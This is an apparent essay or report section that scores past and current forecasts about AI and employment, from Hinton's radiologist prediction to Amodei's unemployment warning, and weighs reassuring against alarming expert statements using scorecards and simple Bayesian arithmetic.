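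At a conference in Toronto in 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton made the most quoted forecast about a single occupation. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, he said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, would outperform them within five years. He added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." Later accounts often leave out the ten-year figure, which matters because that period ended only in 2026.

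Hinton's claim about the technology was partly right. Handel reports that by 2022 many studies had found AI matching or beating radiologists at interpreting images. The American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 approved AI imaging products. But AI has not taken over the whole job, which also includes checking scans against patients' histories, deciding which cases are urgent and discussing the results with other doctors.

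Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was wrong. The number of American radiologists who mainly treat patients rose slightly, from 36,493 in 2016 to 37,068 in 2019. Their share of all doctors fell a little, but it had been falling since 2010. An aging population has since helped to create a shortage that the College calls a "crisis", and some hospitals have backlogs of more than a month. A doctor who started five years of specialist training in 2016 would have finished in 2021, so a country that had followed Hinton's advice would now have a worse shortage. His forecast about jobs could therefore have done harm even if his forecast about the technology had been right.

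Forecasts about truck drivers, by contrast, were wrong because the technology arrived late. In a 2016 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was that machines would be able to drive trucks by 2027. A year later the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental organization, calculated that driverless trucks could make up to 4.4 million American and European drivers redundant by 2030 if adoption was fast. Driverless trucks began carrying commercial freight in Texas only in 2025. The Bureau counted 1.8 million American heavy-truck drivers in 2008, 2.0 million in 2019 and about 2.2 million in 2024.

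Neither truck forecast has reached its target date. The researchers may be roughly right about the technology, but the Forum's high figure would require most drivers to lose their jobs within about four years. Some of the alarm also came from estimates that overstated the number of jobs at risk. Handel points out that some reached three million by including delivery and sales drivers, when only 1.7 million people drove heavy trucks, and some of those drove cement mixers and other vehicles that rarely make long highway trips.

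### Amodei's forecast and others still open

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within five years, or by May 2030. Because he said "could", a strict grader might refuse to score the warning, but most people have read it as a forecast.

Unemployment has not risen toward the level he predicted so far. The US rate was 4.2% when he spoke and 4.0% in November 2026. To reach 10% by the deadline, it would have to rise by 6 points in three and a half years. Such a rise is possible, since the rate rose by 5 points in less than two years during the recession that began in December 2007, but there is no sign in the current figures that it has begun.

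The two parts of the warning are also hard to reconcile. Suppose employers eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and none of the people affected find other work. Unemployment would rise by 6 points only if those jobs made up 12% of all employment. For unemployment to reach 20%, they would have to make up nearly a third. The higher unemployment figures therefore require heavy job losses among experienced workers too. Amodei could be right about beginners even if he is badly wrong about total employment.

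Most of the other open forecasts have later deadlines. Goldman Sachs forecasts that AI will displace 9% of workers by 2036 (PYMNTS, *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs*, 2026). The headline leaves out that the bank expects most of these people to find other work. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), from the consulting firm McKinsey, estimates that about 11 million Americans (6 to 16 million) may have to leave declining occupations within a decade. It expects only about one in seven of them to be able to move with little or no retraining.

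The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that total employment will grow 3.1% by 2034. Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, see a possible decline by 2035, according to Frazier and Turan (2026) in *Scaling Laws*. Comparing these forecasts with actual employment will be an unusually good test, because a naive forecast of continued growth can't match both. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) includes longer-range forecasts from economists and other groups.

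Elon Musk has said that in a good future "probably none of us will have a job", but he gave no date, so the claim can't be scored.

### Most forecasters expected too little of AI itself

People who worried in 2016 about the jobs of truck drivers and radiologists mostly expected too much change too soon. Forecasts made since 2024 have erred in the other direction. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), by the writer Benjamin Todd, compares 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests, were among the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though not by much. What they expected in six months usually took six to 18.

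The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's computer-checked proof came in 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median forecast. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), another survey of experts, put the chance of AI solving such a problem, or helping substantially, at 60% by 2040. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86.

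Todd also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% that September. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluator METR guessed that by December the best model would complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a person 24 hours. Less than two months later, METR estimated that a new model had reached 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the guess much too conservative. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours.

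Some forecasters are exceptions to "almost everyone." *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described superintelligent AI arriving within about three years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later revised to 75%. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and several were his own, so his review is not a random sample. But the errors he found are so large, and so often in the same direction, that a different selection would probably not reverse his conclusion.

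The same forecasters did well on jobs. Todd writes that he and most others expected no large effect on employment or national output by now, and there has been none.

### Does the adoption lag explain both errors?

The experts who underestimated AI were mostly not the ones who expected job losses too soon. Those who underestimated AI in 2025 were mostly right about jobs, while those who expected rapid job losses in the 2010s often overestimated the technology as well. Hinton comes closest to making both mistakes, but even he expected the technology to improve faster than it did if his deadline is taken as five years.

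The adoption lag is part of the explanation, because employers can't replace workers with a system they haven't yet built into their business. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* reports that only 15% of workers used AI daily in May 2026. A forecaster who knew only how capable AI had become would have expected far more disruption than one who knew how few people used it every day.

Yet adoption has been faster than expected. Most forecasters in Todd's comparison thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. According to research cited by Chicago Booth Review, generative AI has spread faster than personal computers or the internet did. If a slow rollout were the whole explanation, the forecasters should have overestimated adoption.

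The rest of the explanation is that assisting with a task removes only part of the labor it requires. If $a$ is the share of work that AI assists with and $s$ the share of time it saves on that work, the labor saved is

$$L = a \times s$$

With $a$ at 5.7%, and assuming AI saves a quarter of the time, the saving is 1.4% of all labor. Even that would become unemployment only if employers cut jobs instead of producing more. The expert panel's median forecast is that AI will assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030. For unemployment to reach 10% on that forecast, AI would have to save a third of those hours, and none of the people displaced could find other work. Amodei's figures therefore require either much faster adoption than the panel expects or AI that does whole jobs instead of assisting with them.

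That second possibility is the main reason not to rely too heavily on this arithmetic, which is based on AI as an assistant. AI systems increasingly complete long tasks alone. In radiology, AI took over single tasks while demand for the whole job grew. A system that could also talk to patients and colleagues, and take responsibility for the result, would have a different effect.

### The labor market in late 2026

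The American labor market looks weak but not disrupted. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, although hiring had stalled and the number of jobs fell by 6,000.

Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The bank also estimates that data center building has raised construction employment 319,000 above its trend (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Subtracting one number from the other would be a mistake, because a laid-off copywriter is unlikely to become an electrician and many construction jobs end when the building is finished.

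The AI-linked layoffs counted by Goldman Sachs average about 5,000 a month, compared with roughly 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals a month across the country. In October 2026 the count was 1,200. But the count depends on what companies say. Some may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because it sounds better than falling sales, while others may not disclose AI's role. Faisal (2026) also notes in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* that the bank has not shown how it counts these layoffs.

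AI may reduce employment more through slower hiring than through layoffs. The Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, calculates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the gap comes from slower hiring. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The 700,000 decline is measured, but the 1.5 million estimate assumes that the old trend would have continued. In the 1930s, telephone companies similarly cut operators' jobs by no longer hiring beginners.

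Young workers show the clearest signs of an effect. According to Faisal, an August 2026 study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% below the expected level. A 2025 version of the study put the gap at 13% and found that older workers in the same occupations were doing fine. If the gap has grown steadily since ChatGPT appeared and continues at that pace, it will reach about 38% by Amodei's deadline. That is short of half, but close enough to make his claim about beginners more credible than his claim about unemployment.

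There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the whole gap. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply from March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. When a company stops hiring for any reason, its youngest group shrinks first, because nobody replaces the workers who turn 26. The 2025 study compared occupations within the same company to account for this, and the gap remained. A general hiring freeze is therefore a less likely explanation, but a company might still stop hiring programmers while hiring salespeople, for reasons unrelated to AI.

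Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, adds that there is little evidence of productivity gains from generative AI at work. If AI were replacing many workers, companies should be producing more per person. Wilkins also reports that unemployment among young technology workers has risen above the average for their industry. This is weaker evidence of AI replacing workers than it sounds, because young people usually have higher unemployment than older workers.

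Goldman Sachs sees the damage in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of technology. These are the occupations where AI is most useful, a pattern that is hard to explain by interest rates alone. AI probably accounts for some of the missing jobs for beginners, but nobody has shown how much. Young people who can't get jobs in occupations exposed to AI may still find other work, as young women did in the 1920s and 1930s when telephone exchanges stopped hiring them. The Stanford figure can't show whether this is happening today.

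Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that Goldman Sachs found in October 2026 that AI layoffs were hitting workers aged 35 and over hardest and that finding a new job was taking about five weeks longer. That delay is modest, but most of the losses of workers displaced in Pennsylvania in the 1980s came from lower pay in later jobs. It will take years to measure such losses for people who lost jobs in 2026.

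### Scorecard

| Claim | Author, year | Claim type | Direction | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47% of US jobs could be automated in "perhaps a decade or two" | Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Technology | Alarming | No agreed measure | Not yet due (2033); cannot be scored as a forecast of job losses |
| Computers will mainly replace low-paid workers | Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Distribution | Alarming | Hiring weakest in white-collar work | Not yet due (2033), wrong so far |
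| World unemployment of 11% in 2020 | Millennium Project panel, 2016 | Total employment | Alarming | 6% to 7% | Wrong |
| World unemployment of 16% in 2030 and 24% in 2050 | Millennium Project panel, 2016 | Total employment | Alarming | | Not yet due |
| AI does better than radiologists within 5 years, perhaps 10 | Hinton, 2016 | Technology | Alarming | Matches or beats them at reading many images, but does not do the whole job | Partly right |
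| No need to train more radiologists | Hinton, 2016 | Total employment | Alarming | Shortage of radiologists | Wrong |
| Machines can drive trucks by 2027 | Survey of AI researchers, 2016 | Technology | Alarming | Commercial driverless trips since 2025 | Not yet due (2027) |
| Up to 4.4 million truck drivers redundant by 2030 | International Transport Forum, 2017 | Total employment | Alarming | More US drivers than in 2019 | Not yet due (2030), far behind |
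| AI solves a problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054 | Survey of AI researchers, 2024 | Technology | Reassuring | Computer-checked proof published in September 2026 | Wrong, 28 years too late |
| No large effect on employment by now | Most forecasters compared by Todd, 2025 | Total employment | Reassuring | US unemployment 4.0% | Right |
| Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go | Amodei, 2025 | Distribution | Alarming | Young workers in exposed jobs about 19% below the expected level | Not yet due (May 2030) |
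| Unemployment could reach 10% to 20% | Amodei, 2025 | Total employment | Alarming | 4.0%, down from 4.2% | Not yet due (May 2030), no movement so far |
| AI assists with 18% of US work hours | *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025 | Technology | Mixed | 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025 | Not yet due (2030) |
| 3.1% more US jobs by 2034 | Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025 | Total employment | Reassuring | | Not yet due (2034) |
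| US employment may fall by 2035 | Metaculus forecasters, 2026 | Total employment | Alarming | | Not yet due (2035) |
| AI displaces 9% of US workers in ten years | Goldman Sachs, 2026 | Technology | Mixed | 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI since May 2023 | Not yet due (2036) |
| 6 to 16 million US workers may need to change occupation | Ramírez and colleagues, 2026 | Distribution | Alarming | | Not yet due (2036) |
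| "Probably none of us will have a job" | Musk, 2024 | Total employment | Mixed | No date | Cannot be scored |

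## How much weight to give reassuring and alarming statements about AI

Twelve of the eighteen AI forecasts in the last scorecard are not yet due, and experts keep making new ones. Until their deadlines pass, a reader can judge these forecasts only by how accurate similar past forecasts were.

### The combined scorecard

The scorecards for all the cases contain 90 claims. The table leaves out four that have no clear direction, such as Keynes's fifteen-hour week, and counts the other 86. "Partly right" includes claims that were right for one date, group or reading but not for others. The table counts forecasts of trade flows under technology, and forecasts of output and income under total employment. Claims of two types appear under the type listed first.

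| Claim type | Direction | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Cannot be scored | Not yet due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Reassuring | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Technology | Alarming | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Total employment | Reassuring | 9 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Total employment | Alarming | 0 | 4 | 13 | 2 | 4 |
| Speed | Reassuring | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Speed | Alarming | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
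| Distribution | Reassuring | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Distribution | Alarming | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Remedy | Reassuring | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Remedy | Alarming | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | Reassuring | 11 | 10 | 14 | 5 | 1 |
| All | Alarming | 3 | 11 | 18 | 4 | 9 |

Reassuring statements have been right more often than alarming ones only because of their record on total employment. Of the statements with a verdict, 11 of 35 reassuring ones were right, compared with 3 of 32 alarming ones. On total employment, 9 of 17 reassuring statements were right and none of the 17 alarming ones were. Some of those nine were easy to get right, because a country with a growing population nearly always adds jobs. On the other four claim types, 10 of 18 reassuring statements were wrong, compared with 5 of 15 alarming ones.

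Wladawsky-Berger (2026) writes in *Should We Fear an AI Induced Jobs Apocalypse* that technological change has repeatedly disrupted labor markets without causing permanent mass unemployment. The table supports that claim. Readers often also conclude that the people who lose their jobs will be fine, but the table doesn't support that.

### How few cases lie behind the table

The 86 claims come from eight episodes at most: British mechanization, the American dispute of the 1920s and 1930s, postwar automation, office computers, the machines and phones that replaced bank tellers, NAFTA, the China shock and AI. Retraining programs served workers displaced in these episodes, so retraining isn't counted separately. All but the first are mainly American, and several overlap in time.

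Claims from the same episode tend to succeed or fail together. Wiener, the RAND panel, the Ad Hoc Committee and Killingsworth all raised alarms about jobs between 1949 and 1964, and the same long postwar expansion proved them all wrong. Counting these as separate failures exaggerates the evidence. If $n$ claims have an average correlation of $\rho$ with one another, they carry about as much information as

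$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent claims. A correlation of 0 means that one outcome reveals nothing about the others, and a correlation of 1 means that all the claims succeed or fail together. With twelve claims and a correlation of 0.5,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{12}{1+11\times 0.5} = \frac{12}{6.5} \approx 1.8$$

Collecting more claims of the same kind would barely help. If the claims have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, a thousand of them carry less information than two independent ones.

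The true correlation is unknown, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. None of the 17 alarming claims about total employment was fully right. If a share $q$ of such alarms come true in general, the chance that none of $n$ independent alarms does is $(1-q)^n$. With 17 independent claims, that chance falls below 5% once $q$ exceeds 16%, so a reader could be fairly confident that at most one alarm in six comes true. If the correlation is 0.5 within each episode and zero between episodes, the 17 claims count as about nine independent ones under the formula, and the limit on $q$ rises to 28%. If the correlation is 0.5 throughout, they count as fewer than two, and the limit is about 80%.

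The middle assumption seems the most reasonable, because a British loom in 1820 and an American bank in 1995 have little in common. On that assumption, the record is good evidence that most alarms about mass unemployment turn out to be wrong. But it isn't a random sample, and it can't establish that the next alarm has only a 5% chance of being right.

### What a statement should do to a belief

An expert's statement that workers will adjust quickly to AI should reassure a listener less if experts often say the same thing before slow adjustments. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing how often people make a statement when it is true by how often they make it when it is false.

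In this invented example, societies adapt quickly to automation in 100 cases and slowly in another 100, and an expert comments on each case in advance. The experts are reassuring in 90 of the quick cases and 80 of the slow ones.

| | Quick adjustments | Slow adjustments | Share matching the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reassures | 90 | 80 | 90 of 170, or 53% |
| Expert raises alarm | 10 | 20 | 20 of 30, or 67% |

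A listener who starts with a 50% belief in a quick adjustment should raise it only to 53% after hearing reassurance. The likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 80%, or 1.125, so the statement carries almost no information. An alarm is twice as common before slow adjustments as before quick ones, so it moves belief in a slow adjustment from 50% to 67%. For any other starting belief, the rule is

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

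where the odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false.

A warning is not useful evidence if it comes from an expert who always warns. If an expert warns before all 200 adjustments and is right about 100 of them, someone who already thought there was a 50% chance of trouble has no reason to change that estimate. The same is true of an expert who always reassures. Incentives can have a similar effect. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab at Yale University, told Charter, a publication about the workplace, that a chief executive who has to lay people off would rather cite a changing environment than admit to bad management. Executives are therefore likely to give that explanation whether or not AI caused the layoffs.

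News coverage also weakens alarms as evidence. If a reporter interviews 20 experts whose opinions are independent and reports any alarm they raise, the invented rates above give an 88% chance of an alarming story before a quick adjustment and a 99% chance before a slow one. The headline "Expert warns of slow recovery" should then raise a reader's belief in a slow adjustment only from 50% to 53%, a change as small as the one from routine reassurance. Readers would learn far more from knowing what share of the experts were alarmed.

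Statements that go against what an expert usually says deserve more weight. *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) reports that Daron Acemoglu, long skeptical of claims about AI's productivity, told the *Washington Post* in July 2026 that the recent acceleration in AI's abilities had surprised him. In the other direction, Newport's *Why Isn't AI Taking Our Jobs* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he was "delighted" to have been wrong about a jobs apocalypse. But several experts can change their minds for the same reason. *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (Oman Observer, 2026, reprinted from *The New York Times*) describes economists who became more worried after trying new reasoning models and coding agents, so counting each of them separately partly counts the same evidence about the technology several times.

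Calculating a likelihood ratio requires knowing how often experts, including the many nobody quoted, raised an alarm before slow adjustments and how often they did before quick ones. The scorecards record only how often alarms came true, so they aren't enough to calculate one. The China shock still shows that near-universal reassurance can precede a very slow adjustment.

Because most statements change beliefs so little, the starting belief matters more, and the record suggests it should differ greatly between questions. The next table applies the same invented likelihood ratios to two rough starting points: a 90% chance that total employment recovers within a decade, and a 20% chance that displaced workers recover quickly after mass layoffs.

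| Belief | At the start | After reassurance | After alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total employment will recover within a decade | 90% | 91% | 82% |
| Displaced workers will recover quickly | 20% | 22% | 11% |

A listener who mixes up the two questions makes a much larger error than one who trusts the wrong expert.

### "We Must Act Now"

The best-known alarming statement of 2026, "We Must Act Now", contains almost no forecast and can't be scored for accuracy, because it uses "may" and "could" instead of numbers. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reprints all four sentences of it. According to the statement, AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", and this "could" transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The statement also includes a demand for action, and it lists large-scale job displacement as a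 possible risk and major gains in living standards as a possible benefit.

Axios attributes the statement's broad support to this vagueness. The statement had more than 200 signatories at its release, including 16 Nobel laureates, and nearly 2,000 within days. The later signatures add very little evidence, because the opinions of people who sign the same text after reading the same research are not independent. If the correlation between signatories' opinions is 0.5, 200 signatures provide as much evidence as 1.99 independent opinions, and 2,000 provide as much as 2.00.

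The signatories' own forecasts are more useful, and many are mild. Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who helped to organize the statement, told the *Washington Post* a month later that the unemployment rate would look "unremarkable" by 2030, according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026). He also described "real, persistent and widening" effects on entry-level jobs. His forecast of overall unemployment is less precise than it sounds, because he defined "unremarkable" as within the historical range. Unemployment passed 10% in 1982, so the lower end of Amodei's warning would also fall within that range.

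Acemoglu, who also signed, told Guggenheim that AI would "definitely" be able to do 10% of tasks or jobs within ten years. Guggenheim's summary gives this as a prediction that 10% of jobs will be displaced, which is a different claim, because employers may not use AI for a job it could do. Acemoglu also called Amodei's figure for entry-level jobs unrealistic.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, reads the statement as an admission that economists don't know what is coming, which is the fairest reading. The statement should make readers less confident in any forecast, reassuring or alarming, but it is weak evidence that mass displacement will happen.

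### The economists' survey

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with excellent forecasting records and 401 members of the public to estimate the probability of different levels of AI progress by 2030. On average, the economists gave a 47% chance to "moderate" progress, which still meant software that can finish five-day coding tasks and help to run laboratories. They gave a 14% chance to "rapid" progress, in which AI outperforms people at many tasks, can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and controls robots that do nearly all household and industrial work.

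The economists expected large advances in AI, but their median forecast for economic growth was 2.5% a year, only slightly above the 2% or so that official and private forecasters expect. They cited slow adoption, an aging population, and shortages of energy and chips as reasons. They also expected labor force participation, the share of adults working or looking for work, to stay close to its existing trend in 2030. It was 62.6% in 2025.

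The economists' forecast for 2050 is less reassuring. They expected labor force participation of about 58%, while the Congressional Budget Office projects 62.2%. The gap is more than 11 million people, using Karger and colleagues' conversion of 2.76 million people per percentage point. News reports that economists expect little change therefore describe only the near-term forecast.

The economists expected labor force participation to fall to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050 if AI progressed rapidly. They attributed about half of the fall by 2050, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. Nearly half of the decline would come in the first five years. The forecast is conditional on rapid progress and very uncertain, with an 80% range for participation in 2050 of 45.5% to 61%.

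Most forecasts since 2024 have underestimated AI's abilities, so a reader might reasonably raise the 14% chance of rapid progress. Raising it to 40% would lower the economists' overall forecast only from 58% to about 57%. This calculation treats the medians as averages, in which case a forecast of 58% overall and 55% under rapid progress implies about 58.5% otherwise. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. An economist can therefore accept that AI has advanced faster than forecast and still expect it to have modest effects on work.

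The economists' clearest recommendation in the survey was government-funded retraining for unemployed people leaving jobs at high risk of automation; about 72% supported it. They expected it to raise participation by one percentage point under rapid progress, offsetting less than a third of the fall they foresaw by 2030. They gave it only a 10% chance of becoming policy.

The record gives good reason to doubt even that modest benefit. Five of the reassuring claims about remedies were judged, and none was fully right. One percentage point is 2.76 million people, whereas the main federal program for displaced workers served about 120,000 a year in the early 1990s. Over five years, a program of that size would reach 600,000 people, some of whom would have stayed in the labor force anyway. The economists' forecast therefore depends on a program much larger or much more effective than any the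 United States has run for displaced workers.

### Autor's and Gimbel's reassurances

David Autor, often quoted as an optimist about AI, is optimistic mainly about the number of jobs. In Conversable Economist's *AI and Jobs Interview with David Autor* (2026), he says that the country is short of workers and that he worries about the "devaluation of expertise". People earn a living from what they know how to do, and that knowledge may lose most of its market value when a machine can do the same work. His claim about total employment is reassuring and his claim about distribution is alarming, and each agrees with the side that has the better record in the combined scorecard.

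Autor also expects AI to differ from the China shock, after which many factory workers never fully recovered their earnings. Gardels reports Autor's three reasons in *How The 'AI Job Shock' Will Differ From The 'China Trade Shock'*: AI's effects will be spread across the country, it will change industries without eliminating them, and it will help many businesses instead of undercutting their prices. The first reason is plausible when applied to towns. Millions of clerical jobs have disappeared without ruining a single town, because there is no "clerical capital of America". But many people in a town can lose their careers even if the town doesn't collapse, and Autor says that many workers could be displaced. His reasons justify more optimism about places than about displaced workers.

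Gimbel's reassurance is about the present. She told Charter that AI was not having a large effect on hiring. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, a write-up of her team's research, compares the team's method to a fire alarm that would detect a burning house but might miss a small fire on the stove.

A stable labor market in the first years of a technology is a poor guide to what comes later. Computers and the internet took decades to change work, so the labor market would probably look much the same now whether or not AI causes heavy job losses in the 2030s. Gimbel rejects the conclusion that workers shouldn't worry and says that something absent today could still happen in one, three or five years, so people who cite her research as a forecast are misreading it.

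Claims about which workers will suffer usually rest on a score for how "exposed" each occupation is to AI, but different measures give different results. Lichtenberg reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five such measures and found that they disagreed most about the jobs people usually consider at risk, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers. Alarming claims about how losses will be distributed have a fairly good record in general, but lists of the occupations most at risk deserve much less trust.

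### Metaculus's employment forecasts

Metaculus gives the most precise alarming forecast. Compared with 2025, its median forecast puts American employment 1% higher in 2027, 0.5% lower in 2030 and 4% lower in 2035. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects growth of about 3% over the decade, so the gap by 2035 is about 7 percentage points, or some 11 million jobs at the 2024 level of employment. The forecasters also expect a workweek about two hours shorter, higher median wages, and an unemployment rate for new graduates almost twice that of 2025.

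One of the site's professional forecasters argues that even an obsolete job takes years to disappear. Employment in photo processing fell by only half between 2010 and 2015, although digital cameras had already removed most of the need for it. Another forecaster expects new jobs and cheaper services to limit job losses until 2030, but no longer to do so by 2035.

The poor record of alarms about total employment counts against Metaculus's forecast of a 4% fall, but less than it counts against the much larger collapses that Wiener and Perot predicted. Metaculus's forecasters also do not habitually predict job losses. Their public record is good, but mostly on questions with shorter deadlines, as Metaculus itself points out. Metaculus has not yet published its forecasts of employment if AI stops improving or if the economy avoids a recession. Until it does, nobody can tell how much of the 4%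 the forecasters attribute to AI.

Moderate alarm about AI and jobs is no longer rare among economists. Chandar's *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* describes a *Wall Street Journal* panel of 16 economists. Five expected AI to cause a net loss of jobs, eight expected no change and two expected a gain. All expected higher productivity. Chandar was one of the five but did not expect a "jobs bloodbath".

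| Statement of 2026 | Claim type | Direction | How much weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could transform the economy within ten years ("We Must Act Now") | Technology | Mixed | Little as a forecast, because it has no number |
| Large-scale displacement could follow ("We Must Act Now") | Total employment | Alarming | Little, for the same reason and because such alarms have a poor record |
| Growth and participation stay near trend to 2030 (economists in the Karger survey) | Total employment | Reassuring | Considerable, if AI resembles earlier technologies |
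| Participation of 55% by 2050 under rapid progress (economists in the Karger survey) | Total employment | Alarming | Moderate, and only if AI progress is rapid |
| Retraining adds one point to participation (economists in the Karger survey) | Remedy | Reassuring | Little |
| Jobs will not run out (Autor) | Total employment | Reassuring | Considerable, if AI resembles earlier technologies |
| Workers' expertise will lose value (Autor) | Distribution | Alarming | Considerable |
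| Little effect on hiring so far (Gimbel) | None, since it describes the present | Reassuring | High for 2026, very little for 2035 |
| Employment 4% lower by 2035 (Metaculus) | Total employment | Alarming | Moderate |

### Does the record apply to AI?

All of these weights are based on the assumption that AI is comparable to looms, computers and imports. Anton Korinek doubts this, mainly because he thinks societies may have only years to adapt to AI, when they had decades to adapt to earlier technologies. He has also told *The New York Times* that the American safety net was built for temporary shocks and that the shock from AI might be permanent.

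Some past shocks were fast. In most smaller cities, the switch to dial telephones happened all at once, and most of the growth in Chinese imports came within a decade. If Korinek is right about speed, these cases are the best guide, and displaced workers did badly in both. But these shocks affected particular occupations or places while the rest of the economy kept hiring. The *New York Times* article names breadth as the other factor that determines how painful a transition is. A shock that is both fast and broad would leave displaced workers with few other jobs to move to, and none of the eight episodes was clearly both. The wide spread that makes Autor hopeful about towns is therefore a reason for concern about the economy as a whole.

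The main reply to Korinek is that adoption will stay slow. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) summarizes the case made by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect the economic effects of AI to take decades. They point out that employers need reliable systems as well as capable ones, and found that nearly two years of rapid progress in capability had brought only modest gains in reliability. If a system makes an error in 1% of its work and nobody knows where, a person may have to check all of it. Companies must also reorganize around a new technology, and factories took more than forty years to do this for electricity.

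The part of this case that depends on what AI can't yet do could soon be out of date. Tawil cites a test of freelance projects that would take a person several days. In March 2026 the best system matched human work on only about 4% of them, but most forecasts since 2024 have underestimated how fast AI improves. Evidence so far supports the argument that adoption is slow. *A New Report Reveals Why Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon* (Potts, 2026) reports that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found workplace use well behind the industry's claims. But AI agents that need less supervision and reorganization could shorten the delay, so slow adoption up to 2026 is only moderate evidence that adoption will be slow in the 2030s.

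A deeper objection is that AI might also do the new jobs. In every past episode, machines took over some work and people moved to work the machines couldn't do. Tawil explains that fast-improving AI could take over those jobs too, before displaced workers have retrained for them. The reviewer who compared workers with horses raised the same possibility in 1966. It hasn't happened so far, but The Ringer's *The Case Against the AI Job Apocalypse* (2026) points to a 1989 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson, "Ricardo Was Right", which showed that it is possible in theory.

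Optimists answer that people will want human care, teaching and company even if machines can provide them, and that demand for services such as health care is far from satisfied. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* adds that new occupations contributed to job growth in earlier waves of technology, particularly where the technology helped workers instead of replacing them. Past job creation can't settle the question, because it is reassuring only if the new work still needs people, which is the point in dispute.

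Each argument changes different weights.

| If this is true | Total employment | Speed | Distribution | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives societies only years to adapt | Reassurance counts less for the next decade, but still counts for the long run | Long adoption lags offer no comfort; telephones and China are the best guides | Alarm counts more, because sudden layoffs do the most damage | Programs that take years to build count less |
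| Adoption stays slow | Reassurance keeps its full weight | Past experience applies | Alarm counts less, because many workers can retire or move gradually | Retraining has more time to work |
| AI also does the new jobs | Reassurance loses most of its weight | There may be no recovery to time | Alarm counts more, because income goes to the owners of AI | Retraining counts for little; shared ownership or cash payments matter more |

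A reader doesn't have to decide which argument is right. If $w$ is the chance that AI belongs in the reference class, the overall belief is an average:

$$P = w \times P_{\text{like the past}} + (1-w) \times P_{\text{unlike the past}}$$

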